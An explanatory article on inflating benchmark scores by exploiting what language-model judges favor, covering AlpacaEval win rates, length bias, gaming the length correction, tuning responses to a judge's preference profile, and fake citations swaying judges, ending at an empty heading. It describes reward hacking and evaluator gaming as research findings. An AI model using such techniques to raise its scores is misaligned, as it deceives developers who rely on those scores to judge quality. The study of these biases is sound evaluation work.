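# Inflating evaluation scores by targeting qualities that language-model judges favor

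## How model judges score responses, and when a score is inflated

Developers of language models need to know whether a new version answers better than the old one. A short program can check the answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question, but a request for advice or a travel plan has no single correct answer, and paying people to read thousands of responses is slow and expensive. Since about 2023, developers have given much of this work to model judges, which are language models prompted or trained to score responses or choose the better of two. Model judges now rank systems on public benchmarks. Developers also train new models on the judges' scores, so the models learn to produce whatever the judges score highly.

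Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the case for using language models as judges. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models, and compared them with the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. If a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, it seems a fair and much cheaper substitute for them. These figures don't show whether it remains a fair substitute once developers start optimizing for its scores.

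### Pairwise and pointwise judging

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring, it grades a single response, for example on a scale of 1 to 10. Comparing every pair of models soon requires a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that grades can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

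The choice between comparing responses in pairs and scoring each one separately (pointwise) also affects how easily irrelevant qualities sway a verdict. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that judges favor wordiness and an authoritative tone more strongly when they see two responses side by side. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which response in a pair each of four judges preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The pairwise verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with about 9% for pointwise scores. In a second experiment, judges assessed only formatting, and both responses followed every formatting instruction. Pointwise scores were identical for 85% to 93% of these pairs. The pairwise judges could declare a tie but did so for 2%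 to 7%.

The flip rate measures how often rewriting a text changes the judge's earlier verdict. It doesn't compare the new verdict with a human verdict on the rewritten text, and people might have changed their verdicts in some of the same cases.

### From one prompt to a win rate

AlpacaEval, a widely used pairwise benchmark, has 805 instructions that resemble what users typed into a public demo of an early chatbot. Most are short, with a mean length of about 165 characters according to EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks. A typical example is "What are the five most common causes of stress among people?", which Stanford CRFM (2023) used to illustrate AlpacaFarm, the project AlpacaEval grew out of.

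The model under test writes an answer to this question. A fixed reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, has already written one. The judge, which also runs on GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain, outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. Suppose the probability is 0.7. The question then contributes 0.7 to a total, the other 804 instructions contribute theirs, and the average, as a percentage, is the win rate: the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins against the reference. In symbols,

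win rate(m, b) = 100 · E[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

where x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model m and the reference model b, f is the judge's probability, and E is the average over all instructions. Identical answers count as half a win each, according to AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI, so the reference model scores exactly 50% against itself. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or usefulness. Whatever moves the judge's probability moves the win rate.

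Arena-Hard also compares responses in pairs, but uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They filtered these down to 500, most of them technical problems. For each prompt, the judge writes its own solution, then compares the model's response with one from an older GPT-4. It rates its preference on a five-step scale, so a heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength from contest results, converts these judgments into a win rate.

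In MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, the judge usually grades pointwise, scoring each reply without comparing it to a reference model's. The benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. For instance, the model writes a travel blog post, then has to rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 replies out of 10, and the model's score is the average.

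### Divergence profiles and score inflation

A model judge and human raters may both give higher scores to accurate and complete answers but give those qualities different relative weights. A judge's divergence profile lists how much more or less the judge rewards each response quality than people do.

A small example shows what follows from such a difference; all its numbers are invented. A developer rewrites a response, which adds 1 unit of length and loses 0.3 units of accuracy. The judge gives length a weight of 0.8 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. People give length 0.2 and accuracy 1.0. The judge's divergence profile is thus +0.6 for length and −0.5 for accuracy. Multiplying each change by its weight and adding up gives the net appeal of the rewrite:

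- Judge: (0.8 × 1) + (0.5 × −0.3) = 0.65
- People: (0.2 × 1) + (1.0 × −0.3) = −0.10

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns a net appeal t into a probability of winning, so a net appeal of zero gives an even chance. The rewrite beats the original in 65.7% of the judge's comparisons and in 47.5% of people's. A developer who watches only the judge's score sees a clear improvement, even though people slightly prefer the original. This is score inflation, a rise in a judge's score without a matching rise in human preference or another measure of quality.

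The judge in the example gives accuracy some weight, but too little relative to length. When a rewrite adds one unit of length, its score rises as long as it loses less than 1.6 units of accuracy, whereas people prefer the original once the loss exceeds 0.2. A rewrite that loses between 0.2 and 1.6 units of accuracy per added unit of length therefore scores higher but serves people worse.

Human preference is also an imperfect measure, so the definition allows others, such as correctness. When Stanford CRFM trained a model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model's win rate among human raters rose from 44% to 55%, and its answers became much longer. The researchers said they did not know how much of the gain came from style.

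Real judges behave enough like the example to make it useful. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. They then fitted a logistic model of the same form, with one weight per attribute, which predicted about 82% of a judge's overall choices. Each judge's weights were nearly the same on different halves of the data, but the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. One judge, Gemma-3-27B, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, so a good part of their disagreement came from how they weighted the attributes. Some also came from the attribute comparisons themselves, since such judges agreed only 66% of the time on whether the final answer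 was correct.

A divergence profile needs people in the comparison as well. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, come closest to publishing one. They model a judge's underlying score as a multiple of people's underlying score plus a separate term for each measured quality:

Z_judge = β · Z_human + γ · X

Here X holds the qualities of a response, and γ (gamma) is how much more or less the judge rewards each one than people do. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six of their judges rewarded bold text more than people did, and creative or engaging writing less. All six also rewarded length less than people did, contrary to the usual complaint that model judges favor long responses. The researchers attribute this discrepancy to method, because they analyzed individual responses, while earlier work compared averages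 for whole models. They also caution that their estimates are associations. They did not alter any responses, so a negative γ for length does not establish how a judge will score the same response after a developer makes it longer.

*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of research interviews, points the opposite way. The researchers examined 40 cases in which a model judge and people differed most. Ten involved very short replies, such as "mm-hmm", which the judge scored lower than people did on most dimensions. Whether a judge favors or penalizes length evidently depends on the judge, the task and the way of measuring, so a developer or an auditor has to measure a judge's profile before relying on it. *PromptOps* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that using a more capable model does not by itself remove the known biases, including a judge's preference for its own model family.

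### Why agreement on existing models is weak evidence

The 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found concerns responses that nobody had tuned to GPT-4's preferences. In such responses, good qualities tend to occur together. Suppose a stronger model's response is 1 unit longer and 1 unit more accurate than its rival. Under the invented weights used earlier, the judge prefers it 78.6% of the time and people prefer it 76.9% of the time. Anyone who tested the judge on pairs like this would conclude that it was an excellent substitute for people, even though its weights are the same ones that produced the inflated score above. The test could not reveal those weights because length and accuracy rose together.

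Dubois and colleagues argue that a quality such as length may predict human preference well at first, then less well as developers begin to optimize against the metric. A developer or training process that searches for a higher score will find the easiest way to get it, and making responses longer is usually easier than making them more accurate.

AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the responses but did not adjust for length or style, because people had shown leanings similar to the judges' in the data they analyzed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit those leanings in ways that probably would not have worked on people. An early version of the leaderboard carried a warning that its judges might favor longer outputs, and AlpacaEval added a statistical correction for length in 2024.

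The same problem is worse in training. The policy (the model being trained) writes responses, the judge scores them, and the policy shifts toward whatever scored well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the problem as a change of distribution. People give feedback on one range of responses, but the optimized policy then produces a different range, for which that feedback is little guide. The result can be reward hacking, in which the policy scores highly on a measure but fails at what the measure was meant to track.

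Experiments with reward models, which are model judges trained on preference data, support this account. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models with high accuracy on other models' outputs, but low accuracy on those of the policy (the model being trained), were poor at training it and tended to cause reward hacking. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), accuracy correlated only weakly with how well the resulting policy performed, and reward models of similar accuracy produced different policies. Drawing on work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical pattern in which the learned reward may keep rising as optimization continues, while true preference levels off and eventually falls.

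Agreement also varies with the models being compared, even when nobody is trying to inflate a score. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed nearly 100% of the time when one model was far better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 more recent models on the second version of Arena-Hard, which has 750 prompts, and compared their ranking with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the reference, the model that all the others were compared against. The worst reference was OpenAI's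 o3, the strongest model in the set. On about 500 of the 750 prompts it beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked.

In 2024, Li and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.80 by the same measure for 20 models. The judge, the prompts and the models all differ between the two studies, so the drop has no single explanation, but it means that a high correlation for one generation of models is poor evidence about the next.

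### Tuning a response and subverting the judge

In all of this, the judge works as designed. The padded response in the invented example still answers the question, and the judge applies its usual weights. Other text raises a score by subverting the judging procedure. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) used a constant output unrelated to the instructions to reach an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (an estimate of the win rate if both responses had been equally long). Anyone who read that output next to the question would see that something was wrong. A response tuned toward qualities the judge favors gives no such sign because it is a plausible answer, so a comparison with human preferences or correct answers is needed to tell whether its higher score is inflated.

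## Asking for longer answers on AlpacaEval

A developer can lengthen a model's answers without retraining it by adding one sentence to the prompt. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues tested how much such a sentence could change a model's AlpacaEval score. They ran six models on the benchmark's 805 instructions three times: once as usual, once with a request to be as concise as the question allowed, and once with the line "Answer with as much detail as possible."

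One of the six was GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's reference model, so its usual answers score 50%. Asking it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for detail raised it to 64.3%. The raw scores in this table show the same pattern for weaker models. The corrected scores use the length correction explained below.

| Model | Raw: usual | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Corrected: usual | Corrected: concise | Corrected: detailed |
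|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 22.9% | 64.3% | 50.0% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.7% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% | 9.2% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 19.3% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

Claude 2.1 and Mixtral both scored higher when asked for detail than GPT-4 Turbo did when asked to be concise. Dubois and colleagues objected that people read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, so the wording of a prompt should not decide the order. That objection applies even if readers like the longer answers. Whether the higher scores are also inflated depends on what people think of those answers.

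### Taking length out of the win rate

Dubois and colleagues approach the length-controlled win rate as a problem of cause and effect. Swapping one model for another changes the judge's verdict directly, through the quality of the answers, and indirectly, through their length. They want to keep the direct effect and discard the indirect one, so they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

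P(m beats b) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the reference. In the length term, d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the reference model. In it, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much that difficulty matters in this match-up. The researchers estimate γ_x once, using all the models together, then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.

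Length enters through tanh because extra length should have diminishing returns. The function is close to a straight line for small values and flattens as it approaches 1 or −1, so a second extra paragraph counts for less than the first, and a tenth counts for almost nothing. Since tanh(0) = 0, a model still scores 50% against itself, and since tanh(−d) = −tanh(d), swapping the two models turns a 60% win rate into 40%. Dividing a win rate by length would generally break both properties.

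To get the corrected score, the researchers set d to zero and average over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 · E[ logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

The regression predicts what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long, without anyone rewriting them. This requires assuming that an answer's length can change while everything else about it stays the same.

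Here is an invented example. The model term is −0.3, so at equal length the judge slightly prefers the reference. The length coefficient φ is 0.9, the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, and there is no instruction term. Since tanh(1) is about 0.762, the two win rates are:

- Raw: logistic(−0.3 + 0.9 × 0.762) = logistic(0.385) = 59.5%
- Corrected: logistic(−0.3) = 42.6%

The model seems to beat the reference only because its answer is longer. At a length difference of two standard deviations, its raw win rate would be 63.8%, and it could not exceed 64.6% however long the answer became. If the effect of length were linear, the predicted win rate at two standard deviations would be 81.8%.

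A developer could exploit the correction by cutting every answer to a few characters, except those that clearly beat a reference answer of similar length. The short answers all lose, but the regression attributes the losses to their length, so the predicted win rate at equal length rises sharply. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

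### How well the correction works

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, a spread of about 10 points, compared with more than 41 for the raw scores. Mixtral's scores barely varied between prompts. But Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points between the concise and detailed prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's spread grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's corrected scores are about twice as high as its raw scores, so its spread is smaller in proportion. Dubois and colleagues measure sensitivity to prompting relative to the scores, and by that measure it fell from about 25% to 10%.

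Some of the remaining sensitivity may reflect better answers, since asking for detail changes what a model writes as well as how much. Developers could also exploit this sensitivity to inflate scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model trained to obey length limits varied between 23% and 29%, depending on the length requested.

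The regression also needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate how length affects that model's win rate, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, and AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a model nearly always writes more than the reference, its score at equal length is an extrapolation.

On the leaderboard, the correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to give shorter answers. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged about two-thirds of the reference length, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model that Snorkel had tuned on preference data, whose answers were 28% longer than the reference's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues see this pattern as consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

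They also compared the leaderboard with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave p = 0.07, so the improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Corrections of this kind are still used. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applied the one built into the second version of Arena-Hard when comparing training methods whose answers differed greatly in length.

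### What people thought of the longer answers

Dubois and colleagues did not collect human ratings of the concise and detailed answers. The Chatbot Arena votes are only indirect evidence about the 64.3% win rate, because they cover different prompts and answers written without added requests for concision or detail.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) came closer to a direct test in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions under three prompts of their own. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one, called Quality Enhancement, for detail, relevance and logical order. Twenty-five people compared these answers with the reference answers without knowing which was which. All were professionals or researchers in the technology industry who knew language models well, so their tastes may not be typical.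 The last column of the table gives their verdicts when the two answers were of similar length.

| Prompt | Judge | Length-controlled | People | People, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

People liked the detailed answers almost as much as the judge did. Asking for detail raised the win rate from a 50% baseline by 15.8 points with the judge and 11.6 points with people, so only about 4 points of the gain count as score inflation. People also disliked the concise answers more than the judge did. When other models wrote the detailed answers, the judge's win rate was 4.7 points above people's for Llama 3 70B and 2.8 points below it for Qwen1.5 72B. These results make it unlikely that most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain in the 2024 experiment was inflation,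 although the prompts differed and no people rated the answers from that experiment.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable, because it was 7.5 points below people's preference for the detailed answers and 24.4 points above it for the concise ones. Maia Polo and colleagues give a general reason to expect this. If people and a judge both value a quality, removing its effect from the judge's scores can widen the gap between those scores and people's ratings.

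But the length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate how often an answer would win at equal length, so the last column is a fairer comparison. There the corrected rate is much closer to people's preference, differing by 1.9 points for the detailed answers and 5.6 for the concise ones. It still fails on Quality Enhancement, where it shows no gain, although people preferred those answers 58.9% of the time against a reference of similar length. The correction seems to have discounted a real improvement along with the added length.

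### Length or information

Perhaps judges prefer longer answers because they contain more information. Someone who asks about the causes of stress may learn more from five causes with explanations than from a bare list. Hu and colleagues develop this explanation into a theory of the win rate that divides the quality a judge perceives into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers whatever makes an answer acceptable regardless of length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, a quantity from information theory that generally rises with length. In this theory, length helps only because more words usually add information.

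To test this, they repeated each of GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times, which added length but no information. The win rate fell below 50%. Asking the model to add unrelated details and anecdotes also lowered it. So this judge did not reward length alone. A weaker judge, Llama 3 8B, gave the repeated answers a much higher win rate.

The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo answer within set word limits. The win rate rose from 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913. Information mass rose throughout, so it cannot explain the drop. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, for instance because very long answers are less consistent. That is plausible, but they don't measure desirability separately from the judge's verdicts, so their theory could fit almost any result.

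More information does not always make an answer better, either. Conditional entropy does not distinguish true statements from false ones, or useful details from useless ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that choose between two answers about an image. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. Raising that share to 50% reduced their accuracy to just above chance. A developer could inflate scores from judges like these by adding confident, detailed mistakes to answers.

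### Length preference in newer judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from information more directly. He took 50 answers and paired each with a version about 2.8 times as long that elaborated on it without adding facts. An unbiased judge, he reasoned, should call these pairs ties. He scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

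| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The idea that judges prefer longer answers because they contain more information therefore fits GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 well, but the other three also favored padded answers. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding and nobody asked people whether they found the longer versions clearer.

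A much larger study seems to contradict this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench comparisons. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues suggest that length bias has become a minor concern under standard pairwise prompts. Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini 2.5 models are in this study too, with correlations of 0.003 or less.

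The difference probably comes from the pairs. The MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, and a simple correlation does not separate the two. If the better models in the set also wrote more, even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation, so values this close to zero are hard to interpret. Norman and colleagues also used a single judging prompt and turned off the judges' step-by-step reasoning, and they warn against reading their result as proof that the bias is gone. Soumik's pairs are the more relevant test for score inflation, because a developer who pads a response creates the same kind of pair.

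Some newer judges tend to favor shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing correct and incorrect solutions of different lengths. An older model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the longer one and 49.5% when it was the shorter one. A newer model from AllenAI picked it 56.2% of the time when it was longer and 81.2% when it was shorter, so padding a correct solution would have made that model less likely to pick it.

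Few studies compare model judges' preference for longer answers with people's. In spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a preference for longer responses of 17.3% among model judges and 12.9% among people, so people shared most of the judges' preference. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which covers questions about software code, the judges' scores rose relative to people's as answers got longer, but length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

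*AudioJudge* (2025) looked at pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and every model judge it tested preferred the longer one. The judges still ranked the systems much as people did, partly because ties made up only about 20% of the data and partly because the bias did not favor any particular system. If a developer lengthened only its own system's answers, the bias would favor that system.

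## Matching responses to a judge's measured preferences

Length is one entry in a judge's divergence profile. A developer who knew the other entries could tune responses to several of them at once. A team of researchers tried this in 2024. They measured which qualities people and 32 language models rewarded when choosing between two responses, then used the results to raise and lower benchmark scores.

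### Measuring what a judge rewards

The team took about 5,200 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, each with a visitor's vote for one of the two. The prompts covered ten kinds of task, such as advice, code and creative writing, plus a group of unsafe requests. Each of the 32 models chose which response better addressed the request. The team showed each model every pair in both orders, which cancels any bias toward the first or second position.

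To explain these choices, the researchers defined 29 properties of a response. Most are general, such as clarity, friendliness, richness of information and whether the response admits its limits. Five apply only to certain requests, such as whether the response supports an opinion the user has expressed. Three count minor, moderate and severe errors. GPT-4 Turbo did nearly all the labeling, usually on a scale from 0 to 3, but the researchers measured length by counting words. Four of them checked the labels and agreed with 93.1% of the general ratings and 85.1% of the detected errors.

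Each property then receives a value of +1 if response A has more of it than response B, −1 if it has less and 0 if the two are level. (For errors, fewer is better, so the signs are reversed.) A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from these values:

P(A preferred) = logistic( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉ )

Here φ is the value for a property and α is the weight the judge gives it. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each judge and each kind of task. Their method initially assumes that a property probably has little effect, and moves its weight away from zero only as far as the data require. Most of the fitted models predicted about 80% of a judge's choices.

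If two responses differ on only one property, the better one wins with probability logistic(α), where α is the property's weight. For freedom from severe errors, this probability averaged 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 62.9% for people. The corresponding weights are roughly 1.16 and 0.53, so this entry in GPT-4 Turbo's divergence profile is about +0.64. The gap was smaller for moderate errors (58.0% against 52.5%), and minor errors affected neither's choices.

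People clearly disliked responses that admitted their limits, especially when the request was unsafe, and they liked responses that supported their stated opinions. GPT-4 Turbo gave more weight to correctness, clarity and harmlessness. Its preferences still overlapped a good deal with people's. In creative writing, the same three properties ranked highest for both, and this was also true of everyday tasks.

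Removing severe errors from a model's answers would raise its score more with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge than with people. Part of that gain is score inflation if the standard is human preference, but none of it is if the standard is correctness. The measured gap between GPT-4 Turbo and people is probably too large, because GPT-4 Turbo also labeled the errors, and its verdicts will naturally track the errors it can find more closely than human votes do.

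### Prompting a model toward the profile

The team next gave four models a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. The message asked for the three properties that the judge favored most for that kind of task or, in a separate run, the three it favored least. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo each judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. Two of the researchers also judged the answers to 80 of the 805 instructions. The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points.

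| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge: favored | Disfavored | GPT-4 Turbo as judge: favored | Disfavored | People: favored | Disfavored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | +12.88 | −3.20 | −0.57 | −5.10 | +3.75 | −2.50 |
| Qwen 72B | +14.47 | −2.02 | +0.71 | −0.42 | 0.00 | −5.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +28.83 | −0.69 | +2.76 | −3.12 | +1.25 | −20.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +31.94 | +2.04 | +0.76 | −27.92 | 0.00 | −15.00 |

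The researchers summarize their results as score changes of up to 31.94 points on AlpacaEval and 0.59 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. The AlpacaEval figure is the rise in GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, from 50% to 81.94%, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. But with GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's usual judge, no model gained more than 2.76 points. The MT-Bench figure is the drop in GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, from 8.15 to 7.56, when the system message asked for disfavored properties. The largest rise from prompting on MT-Bench was 0.37.

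With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, lowering a score was much easier than raising one. Perhaps its ordinary answers already had most of what it rewards, leaving little to add and a lot to remove. On MT-Bench, all eight requests for favored properties raised the score and all eight requests for disfavored ones lowered it, as the profiles predicted. This is a fair test of the method because the team had measured the profiles with a one-line pairwise question, while MT-Bench uses a longer prompt and pointwise scores.

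The human results probably don't test for score inflation. The system message asked for whatever "the judge" favored, and the researchers treated people as a judge with preferences of their own, so the two raters seem to have read answers tuned to human preferences rather than to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. If so, no person rated the answers behind the 31.94-point rise, and the experiment doesn't show whether that rise was inflation or real improvement. If the raters did see those answers, the whole rise was inflation, because GPT-4 Turbo's win rate among people stayed at exactly 50%. Either way, the sample is small. Each of the 80 instructions is worth 1.25 points, so Llama 2's gain among people amounts to three instructions.

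### Training a model on the profile

A system message can only draw on abilities a model already has, so the team also trained two older, weaker models, Alpaca 7B and Alpaca 13B, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes pairs of responses and makes a model more likely to produce the preferred one and less likely to produce the other. The fitted regression, rather than the judge, chose the preferred response in about 4,000 pairs per judge, so the models learned only from the judge's weights on the 29 properties.

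With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, training raised Alpaca 7B's AlpacaEval win rate from 6.52% to 17.34%. With GPT-4 Turbo, it rose from 3.08% to 4.10%. On MT-Bench, the same model gained 0.74 points with one judge and 0.71 with the other, while training it against GPT-4 Turbo's preferences lowered its score by 1.02. All three changes exceed the team's stated maximum of 0.59. Alpaca 13B gained only 0.03 points on MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

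No people rated the trained models' answers. GPT-4 Turbo initially gave Alpaca 7B a score of 3.90 out of 10, and the properties this judge favors most include correctness and clarity, so training may well have improved the answers. The result shows that a judge's profile contains enough information to raise the judge's scores, but not that those scores rose more than human ratings would have.

### Thoroughness

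A direct test for inflation is to show people and judges the same pair of responses, one with more of a single quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this with responses rewritten to vary in length, structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Prompted judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, preferring longer and vaguer versions more often than people did. Reward models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, where the gap exceeded 50%, and least on structure, where it was about 15%.

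This is better evidence of a difference than the earlier comparisons of length, because the researchers altered the responses directly. It also suggests that what judges reward as thoroughness is partly the impression of having covered a subject. A vague answer can give that impression by mentioning many points without making a definite claim about any of them.

This finding still has to be reconciled with the experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which people liked detailed answers almost as much as GPT-4 Turbo did. In that experiment, a model was asked for detail before it wrote each answer, which would tend to add content, while lengthening a finished response may add mostly words.

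Making an answer longer does not reliably lead a judge to prefer it. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 500 pairs of answers to factual and mathematical questions, one better than the other, and lengthened an answer without adding information. Six judges kept their original verdict in 88.4% to 97.7% of cases, compared with 97.0% to 99.9% when they judged the unaltered pair again. In further tests with increasingly long answers, some judges came to favor the added length and others to disfavor it.

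The judge's verdicts on these pairs are hard to change, however, because the answers clearly differ in quality. Across the biases they tested, Ye and colleagues found larger effects in a second dataset, where the two answers were usually closer in quality. Models competing for neighboring places on a leaderboard are more like the pairs in that second dataset, so a small preference for thoroughness could matter more in ranking them.

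### Confident tone

Judges may treat the outward signs of expertise as evidence of it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines concreteness bias as a preference for specific details, such as cited authorities, numbers and complex terms. If a judge rewards these details without checking whether they are true, training can teach the model to invent them.

Ye and colleagues added a plausible but fake citation to one response in each of 150 pairs and recorded how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. Judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same pair, so the table also reports their consistency on unaltered pairs.

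| Judge | Same verdict, nothing altered | Same verdict, fake citation added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

Adding a fake source changed roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's verdicts beyond the usual noise, but almost none of GPT-4 Turbo's. Invented books and quotations had more effect than invented web links. The figures count changes both toward and away from the answer with the fake source, although in one case the researchers examined, the judge's written reasoning openly favored the answer with citations. The researchers did not ask people to judge the same pairs, and a reader who never looked up the source might be just as impressed.

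A citation also differs from a confident tone. The assertive rewrites in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment come closer to testing tone, but the flip rate combines them with the wordier and more flattering rewrites.

There is good evidence that signs of authority change some judges' verdicts, but only weak evidence that judges value a confident tone more than people do. In the 2024 comparison, people disliked responses that admitted limits, which suggests that visitors to Chatbot Arena like confident answers too. The closest evidence of a gap is in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), where three judges favored responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned toward responses that embraced flexibility and uncertainty. That contrast has as much to do with content as with tone, since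 a writer can sound confident while recommending flexibility.

### Profiles of newer judges

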